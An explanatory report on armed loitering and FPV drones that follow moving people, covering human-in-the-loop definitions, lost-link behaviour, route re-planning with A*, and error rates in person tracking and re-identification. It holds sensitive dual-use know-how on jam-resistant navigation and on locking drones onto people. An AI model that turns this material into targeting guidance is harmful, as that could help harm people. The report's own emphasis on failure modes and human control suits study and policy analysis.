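# Drones that re-plan their route to follow moving people, and whether humans can control them

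## What these drones are and what happens after launch

Some armed drones can change course after launch to follow a person or vehicle, and some can continue after losing the radio link to their operator. Weapons that wait in the air for a target date from the 1980s. The early ones often weighed over 100 kg and were designed to attack radar stations. From the early 2010s, manufacturers turned to models small enough for a soldier's backpack, and the intended targets grew to include tanks, trucks and people. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) cites an estimate that the number of states producing such weapons rose from 10 in 2017 to almost 24 by mid-2022. Whether a person can still stop one after launch depends on who or what makes each decision before impact.

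### Loitering munitions, FPV drones and camera drones

A loitering munition is an armed drone that can wait over an area before it dives into a target. It carries its warhead in its body and destroys itself in the attack, whereas a large armed drone such as the American Reaper fires missiles and flies home. It also tends to cost far less. Estimates for the Switchblade 300, a small American model, range from $6,000 to about $50,000, compared with about $32 million for some Reapers. Low prices matter for human control because they encourage militaries to use these weapons in large numbers. The Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that one operator can direct up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once.

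A homing missile also turns to follow a moving target, but whoever fires it has normally picked the target already or knows within narrow limits where it will be. The missile has very little time or space to search. The operator of a loitering munition may launch it knowing only the kind of target and the general area. The models Bode and Watts examined for use against people and vehicles can stay airborne for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 km. Their operators can often call off an attack after launch, which many traditional missiles do not allow.

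An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small drone that a pilot steers by hand while watching the view from its camera. Armed versions carry an explosive charge into the target. The pilot usually flies to the place and looks around there, without the long wait of a loitering munition. With last-mile guidance, the pilot marks an object in the camera image, and software steers the drone for the rest of the flight. Over that final stretch, the drone does the same job as a homing missile, but more slowly. Unlike with a missile, a person steers the drone in the minutes before and can look at several possible targets before marking one.

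Civilian "follow me" drones track people but carry no weapons. A cyclist marks herself on a phone screen, and a camera drone keeps her in the picture as she rides. The drone's software tries to keep a steady distance from her, whereas a homing missile closes in until it hits its target. If the drone follows the wrong cyclist, the film is spoiled. Many models fly back to their starting point when the signal drops.

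Some one-way attack drones cannot follow moving people. Analysts describe the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia has used widely in Ukraine, as unable to hit moving targets because it flies to coordinates its crew loads before launch. Bode and Watts left it out of their survey, partly because they lacked data and partly because they doubted it counts as a loitering munition.

### One flight in order

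The Harop, a loitering munition with a camera, is a convenient example because its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), has published a description of how an attack runs. The description shows at which points a person can control the drone, but outsiders cannot use it to check how crews behave in combat.

The software decides little before take-off. A person decides whether to attack, what kind of target to look for, and which area to search. The warhead already limits the choice of target, since a fragmentation charge suits people and an armour-piercing one suits tanks. The crew, or the manufacturer if the setting is fixed, also decides the drone's lost-link behaviour: whether it should continue, wait, return, land or destroy itself if its radio link fails.

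The onboard computer then flies the drone to the area. Steve Gitlin, marketing chief of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said in 2020 that his company's operators indicate what they want the camera to look at and the onboard computer does the flying. A Harop operator can redirect the drone on the way or move it to a different area. An FPV pilot does all the flying by hand.

The Harop circles over the area while its operator watches the video. On some other models, software may also compare sensor data with a target profile and flag any matches. A target profile is the pattern, such as a shape, heat signature or radar signal, that the weapon treats as a target. The operator of such a model works partly from the software's selection and may never look closely at anything the software did not flag.

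To mark a target, the operator inspects the picture, judges whether an attack is right, and selects one particular object on the screen. An official of Elbit Systems, another Israeli manufacturer, described the action as "really just dragging and dropping an icon". Software called a target lock then keeps following the marked object in the camera image.

During the pursuit, that software makes most of the decisions. It must identify the marked object in each new image and work out how to steer towards it. According to marketing material for the Switchblade, the weapon will track a designated moving target without redirection by the operator. If the object disappears behind a tree, the software may try to find it again, which is called re-acquisition, and may pick a different object. The operator can then decide only whether to let the attack continue.

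The flight ends in an impact or an abort, also called a wave-off. According to IAI, a Harop operator can break off the dive and attack again with the same drone, and crews can recover some other models that have not detonated. An operator's abort command needs a working link. Without one, what the drone does in its last seconds depends on the lost-link behaviour that somebody chose before take-off, without having seen the scene.

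IAI's older Harpy makes much the same flight, but it can attack without anyone's approval after launch. In its original form, it has no camera, only a seeker for radar signals. The crew chooses an area and the radar frequencies to look for. The drone flies there and searches, and when a signal matches, it can home in and attack. The person who launches a Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radar within a general area, and the drone selects the particular radar. If that radar stops transmitting, the drone can automatically break off and go back to circling.

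### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate weapons classify human control by the person's place in "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack, and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the machine attacks with no direct human involvement.

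A related term, autonomous weapon system, means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many writers give the Harpy as an example. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat the US Defense Department's definition as typical of those in use, which states are still debating in Geneva. It expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further input.

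Authors draw the lines of the loop in different places, which matters for anyone comparing their counts. Bode and Watts use a five-step scale based on work by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- a person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack;
- a person picks from a list that the system has generated;
- a person approves an attack on a target that the system has identified;
- a person has a limited time in which to veto;
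- the system selects and attacks alone.

They classify the third step as "on the loop", but by the definitions above it is "in the loop", since no attack happens without a person's approval. The disagreement matters because a person who approves a machine's suggestion may have seen little else, whereas someone who found the target has looked at the scene with some question in mind.

The labels fit moments in a flight better than they fit whole drones. For example, if a drone has a camera and a target lock, the human is in the loop until the operator marks a target, because the drone won't attack anything a person hasn't chosen. Once the drone has locked on and is steering itself, the human is on the loop, because the attack goes ahead unless the operator breaks it off. If the radio link then fails and the drone is set to continue, the human is out of the loop, because nobody can intervene,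 even though nothing else about the drone has changed.

Lundgren and Wood suggest judging autonomy function by function. They use a military model that divides an attack into six phases (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and point out that a system can have a lot of autonomy in one phase and little in another. They are much less troubled by a machine that automatically tracks a target a human has identified than by one that finds a target itself and then hands the tracking to a human.

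Their distinction also shows that "out of the loop" can mean either that no person chose the target or that no person can now stop the attack. A Harpy attacking a radar may fit both descriptions. The drone that has lost its link fits only the second as long as it is still chasing the man the operator marked, and on the usual definitions it is not acting as an autonomous weapon system. If the lock slips to somebody else after the link is lost, the software has in effect selected a new target, and the first description fits too. How the drone is classified therefore depends largely on how reliably it stays locked on the person the operator marked.

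### The 2023 catalogue

The catalogue that Bode and Watts published with their study is the broadest public comparison of how these weapons divide tasks between human and machine. It covers 24 loitering munitions from manufacturers in ten states. Eight of the munitions are Israeli and four are American. At least 16 states have acquired one or more of them. A few never entered service, including the British Fire Shadow, whose development was cancelled.

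These drones vary from the large Harpy to small weapons for infantry. The Harpy weighs a reported 130 kg, and IAI advertises nine hours in the air and a communication range of 200 km. The Switchblade 300, an infantry weapon, launches from a portable tube and stays up for well under half an hour. The Kargu-2, another infantry weapon, is a 7 kg quadcopter from the Turkish company STM with a range of 10 km and an endurance of 30 minutes. Bode and Watts class three of the 24 as mainly anti-radar weapons and divide the others into anti-armour and anti-personnel types (they print totals of 8 and 13 for those two groups, but their lists name 9 and 12). The classes overlap because many models accept more than one warhead, and 14 of the 24 can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people. Manufacturers advertise 18 of the 24 for use in populated, urban areas.

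The findings on human control date from April 2023. Most of the weapons were advertised as having a human in the loop, and manufacturers or other sources described an abort function for a majority of them. All 24 appeared to have some form of automatic navigation. At least eight, including the Switchblade 300 and the Kargu-2, appeared to have software for recognising targets or objects. Bode and Watts concluded that human approval was a widely accepted principle, but that the weapons also seemed to have a latent ability to select and strike targets without it.

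There is good evidence of what companies promised but much weaker evidence of what crews did. Bode and Watts turned first to material from manufacturers and defence ministries, and they say they could not verify whether anyone uses the latent functions. Companies have reasons to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and understate it to diplomats. In 2018, for example, STM advertised the Kargu-2 as able to "autonomously fire-and-forget" at coordinates that the operator had entered. After a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya described the drone as a lethal autonomous weapon, STM still claimed autonomous navigation in its material but stated that the operator fully performs the strike. The word "autonomous" can also mean less than it seems to. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has observed that it often refers to flight corrections on the way to a target that a human has identified.

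None of the catalogue's 24 entries is an FPV drone of the kind that pilots in Ukraine fly in great numbers, so its finding about approval and abort functions does not carry over to FPV drones with last-mile guidance.

### An invented case

A hypothetical attack helps show the times and distances these arrangements involve. An operator watches a man walking across open ground and marks him from 1,000 m away, and the drone follows him. There is no radio link for the last 300 m. The drone could be a small loitering munition or an FPV drone with last-mile guidance. The figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic and don't describe any particular product.

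| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at marking | 1,000 m | assumed |
| Drone's speed | 25 m/s (90 km/h), constant | assumed |
| Distance left when the link fails | 300 m | assumed |
| Man's walking speed | 1.4 m/s | assumed |
| Marking to impact | 40 s | 1,000 ÷ 25 |
| Time with a working link | 28 s | 700 ÷ 25 |
| Time without a link | 12 s | 300 ÷ 25 |

The calculations assume the drone flies 1,000 m, which is close enough if the man walks across the line of approach. They also assume the link works perfectly until it fails for good, whereas a real link would more likely fade in and out.

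The operator is therefore on the loop for 28 seconds and can try to abort during that time. For the remaining 12 seconds, the drone follows its programmed lost-link behaviour. The man walks about 17 m in those 12 seconds, which could take him behind a wall, through a doorway or into a group of other people.

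## How a drone finds its way and changes its route

The simplest way to send a drone somewhere is to give it waypoints, a list of points on a map to fly to in order. A surveyor photographing a field draws a zigzag on a screen and sets a height. The flight computer compares the drone's estimated position with the first waypoint, steers towards it, and switches to the next one once the drone is close enough. This procedure has no way to avoid a tree between two waypoints, and if the position estimate is wrong, the drone flies the whole zigzag in the wrong place.

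Re-planning means computing a new route in flight because the goal, an obstacle or the drone's estimate of its position has changed. To do this, the drone needs a position estimate, a map of obstacles, and a method for searching the map for a route. The X10D, an unarmed camera drone from the American company Skydio, shows how the first two work. Skydio designed it mainly for businesses and public-safety agencies. The company has also shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, mostly for reconnaissance, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

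### Estimating position

A satellite receiver times radio signals from satellites in known orbits. Each travel time gives a distance, and four distances are enough to fix the receiver's position and correct its clock. The X10D's operator manual (Skydio, 2024, last revised June 2026) gives a hovering accuracy of about 1 m with satellites. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming), and tall buildings can block them.

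Motion sensors work without any outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure rotation, and the flight computer adds up the readings to work out how far the drone has moved, but small errors add up too. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount *b*, the position error after *t* seconds is ½*bt*². An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, puts the position off by 0.5 m after ten seconds, 18 m after a minute and 450 m after five minutes.

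Satellite positioning normally keeps this error small, because the software combines it with the motion sensors' estimate and gives more weight to the more certain of the two. Suppose the motion sensors put a drone 100 m along its track, with a typical error of 3 m, and the satellites put it at 104 m, with a typical error of 1 m. The usual method weights each figure by one over the square of its error, so the satellite figure counts nine times as much and the combined estimate is 103.6 m. When someone jams the satellite signal, the software has only the motion sensors' estimate, and its error keeps growing.

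Cameras can do much of the satellites' job. Software picks out distinctive points in the image, such as the corner of a roof, and follows them from frame to frame. The way they shift shows how the camera has moved. Combining this method with motion sensors is called visual-inertial odometry, or VIO. Its error tends to grow with distance, so researchers often divide the final error by the length of the trip. *Multi-IMU Sensor Fusion for Legged Robots* (2025) cites a drift of 0.29% on drones as an example of what good engineering can achieve. At that rate, a drone would be 2.9 m out after one kilometre.

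The error can shrink a great deal if the drone returns to a place it has already filmed, because the software can match the two views. A survey drone does this often as it goes up and down a field. A drone flying straight to somewhere new doesn't revisit any place, but matching its view to a stored map can help. Skydio advertises "Anchor Points" that tie visual references to places on the X10D's map, and the head of the Ukrainian weapons company Fire Point describes a similar comparison in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*.

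The X10D has six navigation cameras, three on top and three underneath, each with a view of about 200 degrees. CSIS reports that Skydio's visual navigation originally worked only below 30 m because the cameras did not pick up enough distinctive points from higher up. The company raised the limit to 300 m by improving its geometric software and using a large amount of its own data. These figures are the manufacturer's own, from an interview with Skydio's team. Height may make navigation harder because the view changes less as the drone moves. If a drone moves 1 m sideways, the ground directly below shifts by about 1.9 degrees in the view from 30 m up, but by only 0.19 degrees from 300 m.

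Skydio gives different figures for how high the drone can navigate by camera. A product page advertises visual navigation at altitudes "up to several kilometers". The manual describes an optional limit that keeps the drone below 50 m when satellite reception is weak, and tells pilots who switch it off to stay near surfaces and objects. If the drone loses visual navigation, the pilot has the best chance of getting it back below about 18 m. These figures can all be true, since a drone might hold its position at 300 m above a sunlit town and lose it at 60 m above fresh snow. The advertised ceilings describe good conditions, and the manual is probably the better guide to an ordinary flight.

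If satellite positioning and cameras both fail, the X10D uses a barometer to hold its height, but it drifts horizontally unless the pilot corrects it. By default, it begins an emergency landing after five seconds without input.

### Mapping what is in the way

Two cameras a known distance apart record the same object at slightly different places in their images, and the difference is larger for nearer objects. The distance to the object is Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the spacing between the cameras, and d is the difference in pixels. If the focal length is 500 pixels and the cameras are 10 cm apart, an object 5 m away shifts by 10 pixels and one 20 m away shifts by 2.5. An error of one pixel matters little at 5 m, but at 20 m it could put the object anywhere from 14 m to 33 m away. Laser and radar sensors measure distance more directly, by timing the echo of a pulse,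 but they add weight and use power.

The software divides the space around the drone into cells and marks each one as free, blocked or unknown, updating the marks as new images arrive. It also blocks a margin around each obstacle to allow for the drone's width. By default, the X10D stays 66 cm away from obstacles in open surroundings. Someone has to decide beforehand how the planner should treat unknown cells. If they count as blocked, the drone may find no way through an open gap, but if they count as free, it may fly towards a wall that its cameras have not yet detected.

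The range of the sensors limits how fast the drone can safely fly. Skydio lists the X10D's obstacle sensing range as 20 m and its top speed with standard obstacle avoidance as about 16 m/s. At that speed, the drone covers 20 m in about 1.25 seconds, and in that time it must detect the obstacle, find a way round it, and turn or brake.

The X10D uses this map even when a pilot flies it by hand. With obstacle avoidance on, the software changes any command that could cause a collision and routes the drone around the obstacle. The pilot chooses the general direction but doesn't fully control the path.

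### A* on a small grid

Once the map is ready, the planner searches for a route through the free cells. Products differ in how they do this, but the standard textbook method is A* (pronounced "A-star"). For each cell it reaches, the planner computes f = g + h, where g is the cost of getting there from the start and h is an estimate of the cost from there to the goal. It keeps these cells in a list, and repeatedly removes the one with the lowest f and adds that cell's free neighbours. The search ends when the cell it removes is the goal.

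For example, a survey drone might have to cross a farm at a constant height, from cell A2 to cell E2. Each cell is 20 m square. The drone can move north, south, east or west, and each move adds 1 to the route's total. A barn marked on the map blocks C2 and C3. To get h, the planner counts the columns and rows between a cell and the goal, ignoring obstacles. The numbers below show the route it finds.

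| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** (north) | | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| **2** | start | 1 | barn | 5 | 6, goal |
| **3** | | | barn | | |
| **4** (south) | | | | | |

The search takes eight steps. When two cells have the same f, the planner in this example picks the one with the lower h. If they also have the same h, it picks the more southerly one.

| Step | Cell expanded | g | h | f | Cells added to the list, with their f |
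|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | B2 (4), A1 (6), A3 (6) |
| 2 | B2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | B1 (6), B3 (6) |
| 3 | B3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | B4 (8) |
| 4 | B1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | C1 (6) |
| 5 | C1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | D1 (6) |
| 6 | D1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | D2 (6), E1 (6) |
| 7 | D2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | E2 (6), D3 (8) |
| 8 | E2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | none: this is the goal |

The planner starts with an estimate of 4, the straight-line distance to the goal. The barn raises the estimate to 6. At step 3, the planner tries the south side, but continuing to B4 would raise f to 8, so it switches to the north side.

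The route of six moves is the shortest possible. Because h never overestimates the number of moves remaining, no route continuing from a waiting cell can be shorter than that cell's f. When the planner takes the goal off the list with an f of 6, every other cell on the list has an f of 6 or more, so none of them can lead to a shorter route.

Now suppose the farmer has put up a silo in the middle of C1 since the map was made. The drone's cameras can sense obstacles up to 20 m away, so they detect the silo only when the drone reaches B1. The planner marks C1 as blocked and searches again from B1. The only gap left is at C4, south of the barn. The drone turns back through B2, goes down to B4, passes through C4, and comes up to the goal from the other side. That takes eight moves after the two already flown, so the drone covers 200 m instead of the planned 120 m. If the silo had been on the map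 from the start, the trip would have been 160 m.

A change of goal can have the same effect. Suppose that on the first flight, without the silo, the surveyor moves the goal 40 m south, from E2 to E4, on the far side of the barn, when the drone is at B2. Every h changes, because h measures the distance to the goal. Counting from B2, B1, the cell to the north, now has an f of 7, and B3, the cell to the south, has an f of 5. The planner therefore sends the drone around the south side of the barn instead of the north, and it reaches E4 in five moves instead of seven.

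A planner on a real drone works in three dimensions, with many more cells, and may have to repeat the search often. Some variants, such as Lifelong Planning A*, keep the results of the previous search and correct only the parts that a change affects.

### Where it breaks

A* guarantees the shortest route on the map it has, but the map can be wrong, for example when it misses thin objects. On a marketing page, Skydio claims that its drones avoid "obstacles as small as a ½-inch wire". In the safety guide for the X10, which shares the X10D's hardware, Skydio warns pilots not to fly around thin branches, power lines, netting or anything else under half an inch (1.3 cm) across. The two statements are only just compatible, and a buyer who read only the first could easily expect too much of the drone near a hedge or a telephone line. Foliage is difficult for camera software in general, because leaves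 look alike and move in the wind.

Light and weather affect the obstacle map and the position estimate, since both rely on cameras. According to the X10D manual, still water and glass can impair obstacle avoidance, and a low sun can temporarily blind the cameras. Obstacle avoidance is off in the dark unless the drone carries special lamps, and Skydio tells pilots to switch it off in rain. Skydio also says that dust, smoke and fog can degrade visual navigation on a sister model, the R10.

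The X10D's obstacle avoidance also covers only stationary objects, and the company warns that the drone may not avoid cars, animals or people. All of these warnings come from the manufacturer, which has legal reasons to list every possible hazard. They show which conditions cause trouble, but not how often drones fail in them.

Stored maps go out of date, as the silo showed. Skydio sells a route planner called Pathfinder for X10 drones that launch from a fixed dock. When it released a trial version, Skydio (2025) said that Pathfinder plans routes using terrain and building data and geofences, which are virtual boundaries that a drone may not cross. Pathfinder has been on by default for docked drones since July 2026 (Skydio, 2026). A building missing from the stored data would not affect the route until the drone's cameras detected it, at a distance of 20 m or less.

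A drone whose position estimate has drifted can still fly safely around a tree, because its cameras measure obstacles relative to the drone. But waypoints, stored buildings and geofences have fixed places on the map. If the estimate is 14.5 m out, as after the five-kilometre flight above, the drone will misplace all of them by 14.5 m, which is most of a cell on the farm. The drone could cross a boundary while the operator's screen shows it safely inside, because the screen draws the drone at its estimated position.

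### What the operator approves

Someone using Pathfinder picks a destination and selects "Fly here now". According to Skydio, the software then computes the shortest path around major obstacles at a constant height above the ground. In a guide for customers, Skydio says this takes one click, leaving operators free to concentrate on the wider situation, and that one person can command up to four flights at once. That person approves a goal and some constraints. The software may also show a proposed path, but the drone follows it only until something changes.

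In the farm example, suppose C4 is a yard where people are working. The surveyor approved a flight that passed north of the barn, well away from them. After either change, the silo or the new goal, the drone flies over the yard without anyone's approval. It may also arrive later than expected. At 5 m/s, the original route takes 24 seconds and the flight with the detour round the silo takes 40, so whatever the surveyor saw at the goal has had 16 more seconds to change.

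The surveyor could have prevented the flight over the yard by setting the right constraint. If C4 is a keep-out zone, the planner treats it as blocked, and a drone bound for E4 takes the northern route. The drone also goes north if C4 is allowed but penalized, counting as 5 instead of 1, because the southern route then totals 9 and the northern one 7. The two constraints lead to different results once the silo blocks C1. If C4 is only penalized, the drone flies over the workers because no other route exists. If C4 is a keep-out zone, the search runs out of cells without reaching the goal, and the drone does whatever somebody has programmed for that case, such as hovering or flying home. A person who approves the flight without knowing which constraint applies can't predict what the drone will do.

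Designers can also give the decision back to the pilot. The X10D has a setting for inspecting bridges and building fronts that makes it slow down and hold its position near a structure instead of flying around it. The pilot then chooses what to do. This is slower and requires a working radio link.

Lundgren and Wood suggest judging each function separately. By that standard, the surveyor is in the loop for the destination but at most on the loop for the path, because the drone follows each new route unless someone steps in. A person moved the goal in the farm example, but when a drone follows someone, the tracking software moves it each time the person takes a step, and any of those moves can change the route.

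## How a drone keeps track of a moving person

To follow a person, a drone's software has to find an object in the image, decide what kind of object it is, follow it from one image to the next, and predict where it will be. The term "target lock" makes this sound like a single act, but any of these tasks can fail while the others keep working. If the box on the operator's screen moves to the wrong person, it may look just as steady as before.

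### Four tasks in one word

Detection means finding the parts of an image that may contain an object of interest. The software usually draws a box around each part and scores how likely it is to contain such an object. Someone has to choose the threshold score below which the software discards a box. A high threshold makes the software miss people who are half hidden, while a low one makes it mistake bushes and shadows for people.

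Classification attaches a label to the box, such as "person" or "truck", but the label doesn't distinguish one person or truck from another. *SearchWorld* (2026), a study of software for drones that search for a particular object, reports a recurring failure in which the drone stops beside the wrong object of the right category. Some labels also go beyond what a picture can show. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian targeting module ZIR can identify "infantry" and "civilian automobiles". A camera records a man's outline, his clothes and perhaps what he is carrying, and the software has to infer "infantry" from those.

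Tracking, in the narrow sense, links the boxes over time. In each new image, the software compares position and usually appearance to decide which box, if any, belongs to the object it was following. Software that follows several people at once gives each of them a number, and researchers count an identity switch when a person's number changes. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) describes a common case, in which an object disappears for several frames and gets a new number when it comes back. A drone following number 7 would then lose its target. If number 7 passes to a bystander, the drone follows the bystander instead. Counts of identity switches generally include both kinds of error.

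Prediction means estimating where the object will be a moment from now. CSIS describes three steps and treats prediction as part of tracking, but it is useful to separate the two because software can keep predicting positions after the camera has lost the person.

Products divide these tasks differently between pilot and software. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system for last-mile guidance, the pilot finds and marks the target and can make small corrections afterwards, as long as the link holds. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, showed CSIS a version where the pilot flips a single switch, after which one algorithm follows the target and another flies the drone. In both cases, a person finds and classifies the target before the software follows it. ZIR also detects targets automatically, so a "lock" can begin with an object that the software found.

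### Prediction, correction and aim

For each new image, tracking software estimates the man's speed and direction from his last few positions and predicts where he will be. It then looks for a box near that place and uses the box's position to correct the prediction. Suppose his box has been moving right by 3 pixels per image and is now at pixel 400. The software predicts 403, but the box appears at 405. Both figures contain some error, so the software uses a value between them, perhaps 404, and slightly raises its estimate of his speed. A drone combines readings from its satellite receiver and motion sensors in the same weighted way.

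If the software finds no box, it can skip the correction and base the next prediction on the previous one. This works well for a few images. After several seconds, the predicted position depends entirely on how the man was walking before he disappeared. The area he could be in keeps growing, so the software has to keep widening its search to find him.

*Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most trackers also assume that objects move smoothly across the picture. A drone can break that assumption by turning or climbing, because the camera's movement may make a man who is standing still jump halfway across the image.

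The drone can steer at the target or ahead of it. If it steers straight at a target that is crossing its path, it has to keep turning and ends up behind. This method requires only the target's present position. Steering ahead also requires a prediction of where the target will be, and a bad prediction takes the drone towards a place the target never reaches. The two aiming points are close together for a person walking at 1.5 m/s, who covers only 1.5 m in a second, but much further apart for a car at 15 m/s, which covers 15 m. When CSIS did its study, battlefield software was still mostly limited to basic recognition and tracking, but CSIS expected future versions to anticipate a target's manoeuvres.

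CSIS notes that a pilot who chases a target from behind has more time to respond to its movements than one who meets it head-on. If a drone flying at 25 m/s is 100 m behind a car driving at 15 m/s, it closes the gap at 10 m/s and reaches the car in 10 seconds. Head-on, it closes at 40 m/s and reaches the car in 2.5 seconds. Someone supervising a drone that has locked on to the car has the same amount of time to decide whether to stop it. For a target on foot, the direction makes little difference (4.3 seconds from behind and 3.8 head-on) because almost all of the closing speed is the drone's own.

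### Why people are harder to hold than vehicles

A person is small in a drone's picture. If each pixel covers 5 cm of ground, a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide fills 90 by 36 pixels, or 3,240. A man directly below the camera, about 50 cm across the shoulders and 30 cm deep, fills 10 by 6, or 60. A slanting view shows more of his body, but he still looks much smaller than the car. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ten years of research, describes one set of beach images in which some people measure between 2 and 20 pixels. It also reports that a standard detector was about half as accurate on drone images as on ordinary photographs. That detector is several years old, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

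People also look alike from above, where hair and shoulders hide the face, and soldiers in the same army wear the same uniform. *Beyond Appearance* (Wu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows two pedestrians dressed so similarly that software comparing only their appearance mixed them up. The paper's own software told them apart by also using body shape and surroundings. One man was near grass and stayed close to a third person, while the other stood on bare pavement far from that person. Those clues worked because several cameras were filming at the same moment. They may not help a drone recognize a man who has spent ten seconds behind a wall, since he may come out onto different ground and near different people.

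Someone on foot is harder to predict from their last known direction than a moving car, because they can stop or turn round within a step, while a car needs room to turn and usually keeps to a road. A person is also easier to lose sight of, since a doorway or a tree can hide them completely and far fewer things can hide a whole car.

People are generally harder to track for these reasons, but vehicles are difficult too. From the air they look small and similar and are often close together, and *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association* notes that bridges, trees and buildings frequently hide them. *HDST-GNN* (2026), which proposes a new tracker, shows an existing tracker switching the identities of pedestrians after they were partly hidden, and of vehicles when the drone changed height. These examples come from videos on which the new tracker improved most over a different older method, so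 they do not show how common the failure is.

### Ten seconds out of sight

Suppose a man is walking at 1.5 m/s across open ground when drifting dust hides him from the camera for 10 seconds. He could then be anywhere within 15 m of where he was last seen, which is an area of about 707 square metres. If there is one person per 100 square metres, about seven people in that area could be him. If he runs at 5 m/s, the radius grows to 50 m, the area to 7,854 square metres, and the number of people to about 79.

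| Time out of sight | Radius at 1.5 m/s | People in the circle | Radius at 5 m/s | People in the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3 m | 0.3 | 10 m | 3 |
| 5 s | 7.5 m | 1.8 | 25 m | 20 |
| 10 s | 15 m | 7 | 50 m | 79 |

The area a person could have reached grows with the square of the time he is out of sight, so a gap twice as long leaves four times as many candidates. A walker who disappears for two seconds is usually easy to find again, because there is probably nobody else in that area. After ten seconds, software that has only his last position would have to pick at random from about seven people.

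These figures are upper bounds for open ground, because the man would reach the edge of the circle only if he walked in a straight line the whole time. In a street, walls and fences rule out much of the area. The direction he was last moving makes some places more likely, and the colour of his coat may exclude several of the seven.

The bound limits the area to search, but the number of people in it depends on how crowded the place is. In a market with one person per square metre, the smaller circle would hold about 707 people. The bound also holds only if the assumed speed is right. If the man starts running while he is out of sight, he may end up outside a search circle sized for someone walking.

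### Finding the wrong man

In a re-acquisition error, the software picks up a different person from the one it lost. It typically compares each candidate with what it has stored about the lost person's size, colours and perhaps way of moving. Somebody has to decide beforehand how close the match must be. A strict rule may make the software reject the right person because they have turned round or stepped into shadow, while a loose rule may make it accept a stranger. No rule avoids both mistakes, because a person seen from behind can look less like their own earlier picture than a stranger does.

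*Borrowed Eyes* (2026) tested this kind of tracking with a camera on a four-legged robot, which followed a small drone while a person walked between them. The person blocked the view for more than half a second 36 times, once for 2.78 seconds. The software found the drone again every time, though it had only one drone to find. In a flight near a stepladder, a loose check on the object's size let the software mistake the distance to a ladder rail for the distance to the drone. It steered the drone 0.68 m off course before a safety function ended the automatic flight. With a stricter check, the drone completed the same route and strayed by at most 0.45 m, although the camera could not follow it for 48% of the flight.

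A person who has gone through a doorway may no longer be in the picture. Researchers distinguish between "closed-world" tests, in which the person they are looking for is certain to be among the candidates, and "open-world" tests, in which he may be missing. Software that always picks the best match will pick the wrong person when the target is missing. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives an example from face recognition in drone video, where the best software put the right name first in 7.6% of cases when the person was certain to be on the list and in 3.1% when he might not be.

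In the invented case at the start, the drone flew its last 12 seconds without a radio link. If the man was out of view for 10 of those seconds, the software might have had to choose among seven people, and nobody could have checked its choice.

### Tests with civilian footage

Most published tests of following people from drones come from general vision research and use pedestrians in parks, on streets and on campuses. In one group of tests, software receives pictures of a person from one camera and has to pick out the same person among pictures from another. For *AG-VPReID*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) filmed 6,632 people on a campus over 20 days, using two drones flown at four heights, two fixed cameras and two cameras worn by people. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) compares two lower heights. The table gives the share of cases in which the software's first choice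 was the wrong person. The figures for the first test cover searches that started from the drone's pictures, and those for the second cover matching between air and ground.

| Drone's height | Wrong first choice, *AG-VPReID* | Wrong first choice, *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | | 64.0% |
| 15 m | 19.3% | 84.1% |
| 30 m | 21.0% | |
| 80 m | 32.4% | |
| 120 m | 47.0% | |

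Errors rise with height in both tests, but at 15 m one error rate is more than four times the other. The people, footage and software all differ, so neither rate can predict performance elsewhere. Comparisons within a single test are more useful. When Nguyen and colleagues matched pictures between ground cameras and people kept the same clothes, the software's first choice was wrong in 8.5% of cases. The error rate rose to 16.3% when people changed clothes, and to 28.1% when they kept the same clothes but the pictures were matched between a drone and a ground camera. The change in camera position therefore caused more errors than the change of clothes. *Scale-Aware Vision-Language Adaptation for Extreme Far-Distance Video Person Re-identification* (2026) reports that at very long range, strong detection and matching software "can collapse".

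Matching a drone's pictures of a man to a ground camera's is in one respect harder than having a single drone find him again after ten seconds, because the single drone may see him from much the same angle as before. Other tests are closer to what a drone does when it follows someone, because the software has to keep track of which person is which throughout a video.

Wu and colleagues filmed groups of 10 to 28 people walking about without a script, using up to five moving drones and one or two cameras on the ground. The main score for identity, called IDF1, is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of boxes that carry the right person's number, FP is the number of wrong boxes, and FN is the number of times a person in view had no correct box. The researchers' own software scored 74.4%, but it pooled what all the cameras recorded, which a drone on its own can't do. The next best scored 60.8%,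 and four older single-camera trackers scored between 28% and 38%. If the two kinds of error are equally common, 74.4% means that about a quarter of the boxes were wrong and that the software failed to follow people correctly for about a quarter of their time in view.

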